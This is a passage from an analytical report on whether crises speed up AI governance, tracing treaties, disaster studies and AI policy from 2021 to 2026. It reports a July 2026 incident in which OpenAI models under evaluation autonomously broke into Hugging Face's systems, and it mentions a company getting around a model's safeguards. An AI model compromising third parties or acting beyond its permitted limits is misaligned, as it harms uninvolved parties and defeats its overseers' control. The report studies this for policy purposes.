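The annex was due in May 2026. Members missed that deadline and extended it to May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), one of the agreement's architects warned in September of the danger of delay. Members recommitted to the May 2027 deadline in November, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May* (2026). States cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications. If members meet the May 2027 deadline, the first signatures will come more than seven years after the WHO declared the emergency.

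Governments moved faster when they amended existing rules. The International Health Regulations oblige states to report dangerous outbreaks. WHO members decided to revise them in 1995 and completed a major revision in 2005, two years after the SARS epidemic. After COVID-19, they adopted further amendments in June 2024. Such amendments do not need 60 ratifications, and these took effect in September 2025 for every state that had not rejected them.

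### What was ready before the shock

The Option Space concludes that a warning shot is more likely to lead to an international agreement under five conditions: a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main powers' interests are aligned and a solution is available. Wilkinson and colleagues reach a similar view from the financial crisis, COVID-19 and the WannaCry attack. They think crises mostly activate existing mandates, forums and emergency procedures, and seldom create new ones.

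In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry locked the files of more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to release them. It disrupted over a third of the trusts in England's National Health Service. Britain had recently founded a National Cyber Security Centre, whose experts had the standing to coordinate the response, and the government afterwards centralised its handling of such attacks. Very little changed internationally because, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

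These cases are good evidence that prior work helps. In every quick response in the table, someone had already drafted the text or built the organisation, and often both. The evidence that prior institutions are enough is much weaker. The Fukushima accident in 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was larger and more experienced than in 1986, but its members produced only a non-binding action plan. Most of the harm was in Japan, and the 1986 conventions already covered notification and assistance, so governments saw less need for a new treaty.

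The Option Space counts the WHO during COVID-19 as an existing institution that proved insufficient because the politics were bad. Wilkinson and colleagues say there was no institutional foundation to build on, because the WHO lacked enforcement powers and had already been weakened. Both descriptions are reasonable, but if analysts can decide after a failure that the institution was too weak to count, no case can contradict the rule.

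Clear causation is also less necessary than the review implies. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had strong laboratory evidence that CFCs could destroy ozone, but they had not yet confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic hole. Results from research flights settled most of the doubt two weeks later. The mine ban treaty took 14 months, although no single shock prompted it and there was no existing agency to host the talks. With so few cases and five conditions, nobody can tell which conditions matter most, and The Option Space presents its list as a rough map, not a way to predict outcomes.

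A larger sample supports one part of the pattern. Debre and Dijkstra (2021), in *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, scored how 75 major international organisations responded to the first wave of the pandemic, from March to June 2020. Their six-point scale ran from no response to new tasks and new policy tools. Twenty-two organisations did nothing or only issued statements, 35 used the tools they already had, and 18 took on something new. The International Whaling Commission did nothing, for example, while the EU agreed to borrow jointly for a €750 billion recovery fund.

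Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations with large staffs were more likely to expand, even after allowing for other differences such as how many cases each organisation's members had. Spare staff can move to the emergency, and some of them will already know the subject. Organisations whose mandates covered the worst-affected fields, such as health and trade, were no more likely to expand than others.

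Debre and Dijkstra measured new activity but not whether it helped. They relied on the organisations' own websites, where a large secretariat can more easily advertise its work, and stopped counting in June 2020. But the finding fits the case histories, and an AI body with a dozen employees would probably not become much more useful during a crisis.

### Decisions can speed up more than preparation

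Governments could also carry out the quick agreements on their own, which neither review stresses. The hotline, the partial test ban and the two Chernobyl conventions required no new inspectors, and each government could see fairly easily whether others were doing their part. The bank rescue needed money and legal authority, which the United States could supply alone. Agreements that needed new technical rules or a bargain over who gets what, such as those on reactor safety, bank capital and pathogens, took years even after a severe shock.

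The quick inspections in Iraq in 1991 come closest to an exception, but they depended on the IAEA's long experience and on Iraq's defeat.

An AI crisis could therefore quickly produce a hotline between Washington and Beijing, a duty to report serious incidents, or a temporary halt to an easily observed activity. A verified limit on training runs would take much longer unless people had already worked out how to check it. The Option Space expresses doubt that any AI body combines technical skill and diplomatic standing as the IAEA did in 1986.

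To see how much this matters in the simple model, suppose that the four years of the US–Chinese agreement consist of two years of preparation, such as developing and testing ways to verify a limit on computing power, and two years of bargaining. A crisis two years from now cuts the bargaining to three months, but the preparation still takes two years. These numbers are invented, and the median time to the point of no return is again three years.

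If nobody has prepared, the agreement comes 4.25 years from now and has about a 30% chance of being in time, compared with 36% for serious talks that start today at the normal speed. If experts have used the two years before the crisis to prepare, the agreement comes 2.25 years from now and the chance is about 67%. All three figures assume that governments negotiate seriously, which is more plausible after a crisis than before one.

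The division into two halves oversimplifies, because preparation also speeds up when governments care about it, as work on the IAEA's safeguards rules did after 1963. Some preparation is also hard to do in calm times, since few officials will spend money on a treaty that nobody expects to sign. But the order of the results holds for a wide range of numbers. The reply to premise 2 is therefore only partly right. Lead times from calm periods overstate how long governments take to decide, but may be about right for the technical work.

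### Shocks that changed little

All six crises are in the table because people remember them, partly for what happened afterwards. A chemical leak that led to two weeks of headlines and no law would rarely become a case study. In *Silver Linings*, Matejova argues that oil spills can push institutions onto a new path, using three of the most consequential spills in recent history: the Torrey Canyon, Santa Barbara and the Exxon Valdez. All three led to reforms. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. But we can't estimate how often spills lead to reform by studying only the most consequential ones.

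To learn how often crises lead to change, researchers have to start with the crises and count what followed. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) did this for 85 countries. It used governments' ratings of their own progress, on a scale from 1 to 5, on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk under a UN framework, such as early warning and public education. The study compared each country's average score in 2007–2011 with its average in 2011–2015, and tested whether countries that had suffered unusually many or unusually severe disasters in the earlier period improved more. It measured severity by deaths, people affected and economic losses, each relative to the country's own long-term average.

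Countries that had worse disasters than usual did not improve more than others. The relationship between disaster losses and progress was very weak and slightly negative, and it stayed that way when the researchers changed the baseline period or allowed for income, type of hazard and starting score. About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but individual results varied a great deal. Chile's economic losses were more than five times its average, and its score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest gain in the sample. Japan's losses were more than three times its average, mostly because of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, and its score did not change.

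The scores are the weakest part of the study. Officials graded their own governments, and a disaster may have made them stricter, which would hide real improvement. For example, a warning system that looked fine in 2009 would look worse after it failed. A government can also adopt a very important law without much changing its average across 22 items. Nohrstedt and colleagues acknowledge that the data are subjective but note that countries gained nothing by inflating their scores.

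A second study, *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022), looks at more concrete actions. It matched 673 disasters with about 3,600 measures, such as flood defences and evacuation plans, that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. Disasters again had a limited effect overall, and the number of deaths made almost no difference. Large economic losses did lead to more protection against the same kind of disaster, but only in countries with stable politics and a civil service that appoints people on merit. The MIT Press Reader's *Do Extreme Weather Events Change Climate Policy?* describes a similar result by the political scientist Lauri Peterson, who found that climate policy generally increased little after weather disasters but did increase in highly functioning democracies.

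Severe shocks may even slow policy down. In the model in *Defocusing disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026), a disaster makes voters more worried about the climate, which favours laws to cut emissions, but it also destroys property, so governments spend money and effort on rebuilding. If the damage is great enough, the second effect is larger, and the worst disasters produce the least new policy.

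Their example is a series of storms that hit Western Europe in 1990. Concern about global warming rose most in the countries with the greatest damage relative to the size of their economies, but those countries had the smallest increases in the number of new climate laws per year. Luxembourg, the worst hit, had no increase. The sample is small, many other things affected European climate law over the following years, and the researchers call the exercise an illustration, not a conclusive test. But it is a useful warning against treating public alarm as a measure of how much governments will do.

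How far this applies to AI depends on the kind of shock. Floods and storms are familiar, and most governments already have a policy on them, so officials learn little from one more flood. An AI system that escaped its developers' control and did serious damage would be new, and people would blame a company for it. Galanis and colleagues cite work by Thomas Birkland suggesting that disasters caused by people lead to policy learning more reliably than natural ones do. AI rules also cost governments less than cutting emissions does, so rebuilding would compete with them less for money, though it could still take up leaders' time.

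These studies also measure the policies of countries and cities, not treaties, and few of the disasters they cover were as large as Chernobyl. They are therefore weak evidence about how governments would respond to an extreme AI disaster, but better evidence about the smaller incidents that are likely to come first. Most of those incidents will probably have little effect on policy, so anyone planning to wait for a warning shot should expect several to pass without much response. Countries that are already well governed will probably respond more.

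### The cost of haste

Quick responses can also be bad ones. Nohrstedt and colleagues (2021) note that public anger after a disaster can push politicians into hasty or disproportionate measures, because they need to show determination. The usual example is the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks later, with little debate on a long and technical text. The government later used one section of it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2014 a federal watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, found no case in which that programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States.

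Expiry dates are a common safeguard against hasty laws. The section was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it and did not end the bulk collection until 2015. Critics make a more serious charge about the invasion of Iraq, which the American government justified partly by the fear of terrorism after the attacks, though Iraq had not carried them out.

Even a sensible measure may be aimed too narrowly at the last disaster. After the September 11 attacks, regulators required airlines to fit cockpit doors that hijackers could not break down. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board. The doors may well have prevented more deaths than that, but their designers had been thinking about attackers in the cabin.

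The 2022 study of cities by Nohrstedt and colleagues suggests that this narrowing is common. Cities that had experienced more frequent disasters took fewer measures against the kinds they had not recently had. If the first serious AI crisis is a terrorist attack planned with a freely downloadable model, governments may restrict such models and pay less attention to systems that companies run privately for their own research. Those systems could be the greater danger if the main risk is losing control of AI that automates research.

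An AI crisis could also push governments away from cooperation. If an AI system from one country damaged another's power grid, leaders might treat the event as an attack and hurry to build stronger systems of their own. The Option Space says that a warning shot may backfire when powerful states see an advantage in acting alone. COVID-19 had some of this effect, as the United States and China argued over where the virus came from and rich countries bought up the early vaccines.

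These drawbacks have to be weighed against the risks of waiting. If waiting would mean passing the point of no return, a poor rule that governments can amend is probably better than none. The Montreal Protocol, for example, began with cuts that were too small and became effective through later revisions. But a mistake that starts a race between states is much harder to undo.

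## How fast governments have responded to AI, 2021 to 2026

Governments have a short record on AI policy that can be compared with their record on mine bans and reactor conventions. Most of the AI record predates any serious AI accident, so it mainly shows how fast governments act when nothing has gone badly wrong. The exception is their response to an incident in July 2026, which is the closest yet to a test of whether alarm makes governments act faster on AI.

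### Institutions built without a crisis

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a few uses and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants.

| Step in the AI Act | Date | Time from the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | |
| Parliament and member states agree on a text | December 2023 | 2 years 8 months |
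| The law enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| The first bans apply | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Duties for most high-risk uses apply | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the amendment to 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline. The FDA had similar trouble after 1962, when the law was clear but experts had not yet worked out how to apply it.

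Seven years is too long an estimate for the most advanced models, though. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months later. Because the law was already in progress, negotiators could respond fairly quickly by adding a chapter on these models, and its duties began to apply two years and eight months after ChatGPT appeared. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission's power to fine them was due to start in August 2026.

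The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. One committee studied what a treaty might contain from 2019 to 2021, and another negotiated the text from the spring of 2022 to March 2024. The whole process took more than four years, though two years of negotiation is quick for a treaty. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it had not reached that number by the end of 2025.

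The negotiators also let each government choose how it deals with private companies, and they left national security work outside the treaty. The treaty is about human rights and democracy, and even in full force it would do little about dangerous training runs.

Britain moved much faster by creating a body that needed no legislation. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, and that November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. By February 2024, ten months after the first announcement, the institute was testing models, and in May it published results for five of them. In 2025 it became the AI Security Institute and reported a budget of about £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100.

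The institute started in less than a year, and it was quick for much the same reasons as NASA. It had money at the outset and recruited people who already knew the work, several of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But it tests models because their makers allow it to, and no British law obliges them to. Ministers have discussed such a law since 2024, but the work that requires legal power has not begun. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.

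The United States set up a similar institute in November 2023, a few days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and his administration later removed "safety" from the institute's name. Executive action is fast partly because few people have to agree to it, which also makes it easy to undo.

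### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party from start to finish on their own. They urge policymakers to treat it as a clear warning shot. The incident fits the definition of a warning shot well because it did real damage to a company but physically hurt nobody.

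Some security experts had long said that governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked several specialists whether the OpenAI incident was such an event. Connor Leahy of the campaign group Control AI said that people in Washington were already alarmed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge doubted that the incident would bring regulation by itself, but thought it might as one of several, because Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials only months earlier with its ability to find software flaws.

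| Date | Event | Days from OpenAI's admission |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 before |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | 0 |
| 23 July | House members propose a federal power to halt AI systems, and audits by accredited firms | 2 |
| 4 August | Five senators write to the administration about its oversight of advanced AI | 14 |
| 16 September | One senator blocks a "kill switch" bill | 57 |
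| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House, and one senator blocks an AI safety bill | 70 |
| 4 October | Trump announces an AI task force | 75 |
| 3 December | The task force and the companies set dates for the accord | 135 |
| 31 December | Deadline for hiring outside auditors | 163 |
| 31 January 2027 | Deadline for minimum internal standards | 194 |

### What became of the bills

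Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes the two House proposals, which were ready within two days. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, the Department of Homeland Security could order companies to shut down models that endangered lives or the economy. The other bill, from a bipartisan group of six members, would require developers of the most powerful models to submit to security audits by firms accredited by the Department of Commerce. Such bills take longer than two days to write from scratch. Senator Mark Warner had also proposed, before OpenAI's admission, that companies submit their strongest models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. Much as Kingdon's account would predict, lawmakers had been developing solutions before the problem arose.

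Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the Kill Switch Act, which would apply to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Systems that their operators offer to others would also need to have earned at least $500 million the year before. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop these systems and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

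The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Incidents are reportable only if they happen outside structured testing, and the break-in began during a test. The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to others, and one of the models involved was unreleased. The revenue threshold could also exclude a powerful new system during its first year on sale. Hurried drafting may explain some of these gaps, and amendments could fix them.

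The bill would also give the work to the Department of Homeland Security, despite its long record of management problems. The department would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules. Even if Congress passed the bill at the end of December, the rules would come about eight months after the incident. By then, no one would have tested whether the department could distinguish dangerous models from those that only seem alarming.

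Senate interest revived in September. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Five days later, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate's bills. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone.

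Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked Kennedy's bill the same day, as Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, which Belmore (2026) cites in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*.

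An objection of this kind is weak evidence of how the Senate would vote. It stops a bill only because the leadership has not set aside time for the ordinary procedure, in which senators debate the bill and a majority can overrule one opponent. It does show that by late September, five weeks before an election, leaders did not consider AI safety urgent enough to make that time.

Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was himself negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On the morning of Warner's attempt, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated and that the committee could now take up a bill only in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the arrival of the new Congress in January.

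State law is one obstacle that a crisis would not automatically remove, because people who agree about the danger of AI can still block each other over whether states or the federal government should regulate it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on audits and incident reporting that may be the audit proposal of 23 July, would originally have stopped states from adding certain duties of their own. Lieu says he would reject federal rules that prevent states from setting stricter ones. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published a summary under which stricter state laws would survive, but no revised text had followed by the end of the month.

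By early December 2026 none of these bills had become law. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee, though Lieu wanted it passed before January. If it isn't, he will be in a better position to pass it afterwards, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there.

### Powers the government already had

The fastest binding action of 2026 was the imposition of export controls on two Anthropic models, which came before the incident and needed no new statute. In early June, as Kahn and Forlini recount, Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. The order expressly did not create a licensing system. That month the administration also imposed the export controls on Mythos and on Fable, a public version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, because Amazon had found a way around some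 of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch off both models for everyone, including its own staff. The controls ended after two weeks, once Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards. At about the same time, OpenAI said the government had asked it to hold back one of its models, which it released widely on 9 July after talks about safeguards.

The American government stopped two of the world's most advanced models within days, using trade powers that Congress had not designed for that purpose. This supports Brundage's 2024 advice to rely on existing legal powers. It also shows that governments can sometimes act quickly enough to affect an AI company.

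The drawback is that nobody outside the administration could tell what the rules were. On 4 August five Democratic senators sent the administration a letter about what *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Mark Warner's office, calls its unpredictable oversight and opaque standards. The letter was mainly about how officials had treated Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and was only loosely a response to the break-in. The day before, the administration had announced that the framework for its voluntary reviews was finished, but it did not publish the contents or say when companies would begin to use the framework (Fortune, 2026). A company trying to obey such a system has to guess what the rules are, and a later administration could use the same powers to punish a company it disliked.

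### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day Cruz objected to Warner's bill, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team confirms that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

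The voluntary accord is sensibly designed, and it covers models in training, which matters after an accident involving an unreleased model. Peter Wallich, a former official at Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation does not cover models that companies use only internally. The accord is broader than much of the law in this respect.

The document creates no legal duties, though it allows that laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says it makes self-regulation the US government's response to a series of safety failures. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

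On 4 October, Trump announced a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). By mid-October it had started work and told the companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

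The accord set no deadlines, but the companies and the task force agreed to some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

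Oddly, auditors will start work a month before the companies need to have the standards that the auditors are supposed to check, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will choose their own auditors, whereas under the House bill of 23 July the government would have accredited them. According to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the promised controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Whether any company can ensure that in 2027 is partly a research question that a deadline will not settle.

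By September, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own and OpenAI had disclosed another, so the 70 days also shouldn't be read as the time it takes to respond to a single incident. If the accord was a response to the whole series, parts of that response took much less than 70 days, and some of the pressure had been building since Mythos in April.

### A narrow ban that became law

Europe produced a binding rule about as quickly, though for a much smaller problem. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children. Apps that "undress" people in photographs had existed for years, but these images were being made in public on a major platform. European lawmakers added a ban on AI tools that make such images to the same amendment that postponed the high-risk duties.

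The AI Act amendment banning nudification apps entered into force about seven months after the scandal. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and it began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). That was eleven months after the scandal, which is fast for the EU. Banned practices carry the AI Act's heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

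Several things made the ban easy to add. The Commission had proposed the amendment in November 2025, before the scandal, so there was already a bill to add it to. The AI Act already had a list of forbidden practices and authorities to enforce it. The victims were identifiable, hardly anyone defended the product, and officials can recognise what such an app does without new methods of testing.

A rule against losing control of an advanced model would have few of these advantages. Experts still disagree about how to test for the danger, and the companies involved are among the most valuable in the world. The ban is good evidence that a shock can push a clear prohibition through a legislature in months when a suitable law is already under discussion, but poor evidence that the same legislature could write a competent safety regime for advanced AI that quickly, especially since the same text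 postponed its high-risk rules because standards were lacking.

### Appeals and obligations in November 2026

Diplomatic activity picked up after the summer's incidents, but nearly all of it consisted of requests and intentions.

| Move | What it asks for or promises | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese planning agency, 3 November | Faster AI legislation, and safety standards from development through use | Nothing yet |
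| Paris Call, 9 November | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | A political promise, without deadlines |
| UN Secretary-General, 23 November | A global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight | Nothing |
| British prime minister, 30 November | A "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | Nothing yet |

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories set no common limits on risk. Shared alerts could still be useful, as the convention on notification was after Chernobyl, provided companies use them even when the news is embarrassing.

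António Guterres has called for the world to agree on AI oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), but no one is bound to meet that deadline. His term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue it. Most multilateral agreements, including the one on pandemics, have taken much longer than a year.

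*We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Burnham's proposal, which covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China, and leaders used it in 2008. But its communiqués are not binding, and a compact that satisfied both countries could easily be vague.

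China's announcement, reported by the news site ifeng in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026), may matter most in practice if it leads to a statute, because Chinese companies would have to obey the law. But the plan is national and gives other countries no right to check anything.

### Weeks to a pledge

This record can be read as refuting the claim that governments are too slow for short timelines. Legislators had bills ready within two days, and the most important companies had signed common commitments within ten weeks. Auditors should be in place less than six months after the incident, sooner than the American nuclear industry founded its safety body after Three Mile Island. The administration behind the accord had also come into office hostile to AI regulation, which makes its change of direction more impressive.

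The opposing reading is that governments produced only a promise within weeks. A company that ignores the accord breaks no law and pays no fine. Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues found that treaties without enforcement have a poor record. That evidence is about states, and companies may behave differently when customers and investors are watching, but it is not encouraging. The nuclear industry's safety body worked alongside a federal regulator that could close a plant.

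The second reading is closer to the truth if the question is about lead time, because none of the accord's auditors has yet had to tell a company that its controls do not work and seen how the company responds. Still, "without penalties" slightly understates the pressure. Every signatory had watched the government force Anthropic to switch off its best models in June, and a company might reasonably fear a similar response if it broke a promise to the president, even though the accord threatens none. The pledge is therefore somewhat stronger than its text, but that extra strength depends on the attention and goodwill of one administration.

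### What a small shock can show about a large one

Nobody died in the Hugging Face incident, and most people's lives went on as before. People who expect a major crisis to transform AI policy can therefore say that their prediction has not been tested yet. They are largely right, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose someone is evenly divided between a hopeful view, on which an AI disaster with mass harm would probably produce a binding American law within months, and a gloomy view, on which it probably would not. On either view, an incident without mass harm should be unlikely to produce one. If the chance of no new statute within five months of such an incident is 90% on the hopeful view and 97% on the gloomy one, then seeing no statute lowers confidence in the hopeful view only from 50% to about 48%.

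The same result is much stronger evidence against the bolder claim that any vivid warning shot will be enough. If a statute by now had a 60% chance under that claim and only a 5% chance otherwise, someone who thought the claim 50% likely should now think it about 30% likely. This drop is provisional, because five months is a short time and Lieu's bill may yet pass. It still matters for any plan that relies on a frightening near miss, and it fits the evidence from floods and storms, most of which also left policy largely unchanged.

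A disaster with many victims would probably overcome some of what stopped the bills. Leaders would find time for debate, and a single senator would find it much harder to object. A disaster would do much less to settle the arguments over state law, and almost nothing to supply the missing standards for judging whether a model is safe. Without those standards, a panicked Congress could quickly pass the Kill Switch Act and Homeland Security would still be unable to say when to use it.

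A larger crisis might also begin where officials can't see it. Covino and colleagues think the July incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the AI laws of California, Illinois and New York, and there was no federal duty to report it. The public learned of it because the victim was another company, which disclosed it five days before OpenAI did. If the models had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, Congress and the White House might never have learned there was anything to respond to. Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask AI companies how often their internal models acted outside their permitted limits in the past year, and how many of those cases the companies disclosed to anyone.

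## Preparing before a crisis: proposals and exercises

Some people who doubt that governments will act in time want to do the slow work now, so that governments can finish quickly if a crisis makes them willing. In the earlier example with invented numbers, two years of preparation raised the chance of a timely US–Chinese agreement after a crisis from about 30% to 67%. That example treated preparation as a single block of work, but some parts are much easier to do early than others.

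| Part of the lead time | What people can do now | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a law or treaty | Draft it, in clauses that work separately | The bargain over who gives up what |
| Verification | Build and test tools that measure the use of computing power | Access to other countries' data centres |
| Staff | Hire people and train them on current models | Growth to full size |
| Emergency powers | Pass a law that defines the powers and what triggers them | The decision that a trigger condition exists |
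| Contacts between rivals | Set up a channel and decide who answers it | Agreement on what to do |
| Political consent | Explain the danger to officials and the public | Votes, signatures and ratification |

Emergency powers are an intermediate case because a legislature has to approve them before a crisis. The Senate's failure to pass any AI safety bill in September 2026 suggests that this approval is hard to get.

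### Drafts, mandates and channels

The Chatham House paper by Wilkinson and colleagues has the longest list of proposals. It recommends that governments keep treaty texts ready for a crisis. In the first draft, states would settle the main obligations, the wording and a general approach to compliance. The text would be modular, so that after an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, for instance, governments could adopt only the part on biological weapons. Existing bodies would do much of the enforcement.

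Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, gases that had replaced CFCs. The United States had led the drafting of a complete text years before the politics were favourable. They say that this sped up an agreement on protecting the ozone layer, but these gases do the ozone layer little harm, and the amendment's aim was to limit global warming. The case shows that a draft can stay useful for years. However, no sudden crisis preceded the amendment, and it extended a treaty that had been in force for more than 25 years, whereas AI has no such treaty to amend.

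The proposal also requires more consent than it seems to. If states settle the main obligations in the first draft, they have already done much of the bargaining that the crisis was supposed to make possible. Wilkinson and colleagues would let governments support a draft while postponing decisions about enforcement and how to share costs. Those may be the hardest questions, and a similar one has held up the pandemic agreement since 2025. Independent experts can write a text without governments' consent, as Scher and colleagues did, but then no government has checked it against its own interests.

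Wilkinson and colleagues would also give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and the funding to carry it out. National laws would define in advance when emergency powers apply. Officials could then quickly demand data from a company or temporarily restrict a system, subject to court review. Teams from several countries' institutes would help diagnose the failure, much as WHO teams investigate outbreaks. Defining emergency powers in advance saves time only if somebody notices that the conditions for using them are met, and the break-in of July 2026 probably fell below the reporting thresholds of the state laws then in place.

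Proposals for rivals include diplomatic back channels, like the hotline between Moscow and Washington, and more contact between technical experts. Scientists from the United States and China have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023. These contacts are cheap and require no concessions from either side, so they are probably the easiest of the proposals to achieve.

### Tools and trained people

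Guest's priorities in 2023 were narrower. He was most enthusiastic about ways to monitor computing power, such as chip features that let a company prove what kind of training run it has done, and rules that make cloud providers check their customers' identities. He thought his agreement would be unenforceable without such measures. He was 80% confident that he would still consider them a high priority after another month of thought.

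He was less sure about helping experts in different countries reach a shared view of misalignment. He thought it about 80% likely that several people should spend some of their time on this, but could imagine lowering that to 40% after a month's thought. He hoped somebody would organise general dialogues between the United States and China, but thought specialists in AI governance had better uses for their time.

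At the time, about 100 people worked on AI governance with a focus on long-term risks. Guest suggested that the equivalent of about eight of them should work full-time on international safety agreements over the next two years, not counting those developing monitoring tools. They would do research, write concrete proposals and watch for opportunities. A serious push for an agreement would need 20 to 30 people, and he advised against starting one without an exceptional opportunity. This seems a sensible way to prepare for an event whose date is unknown, because most people can do other work until they are needed.

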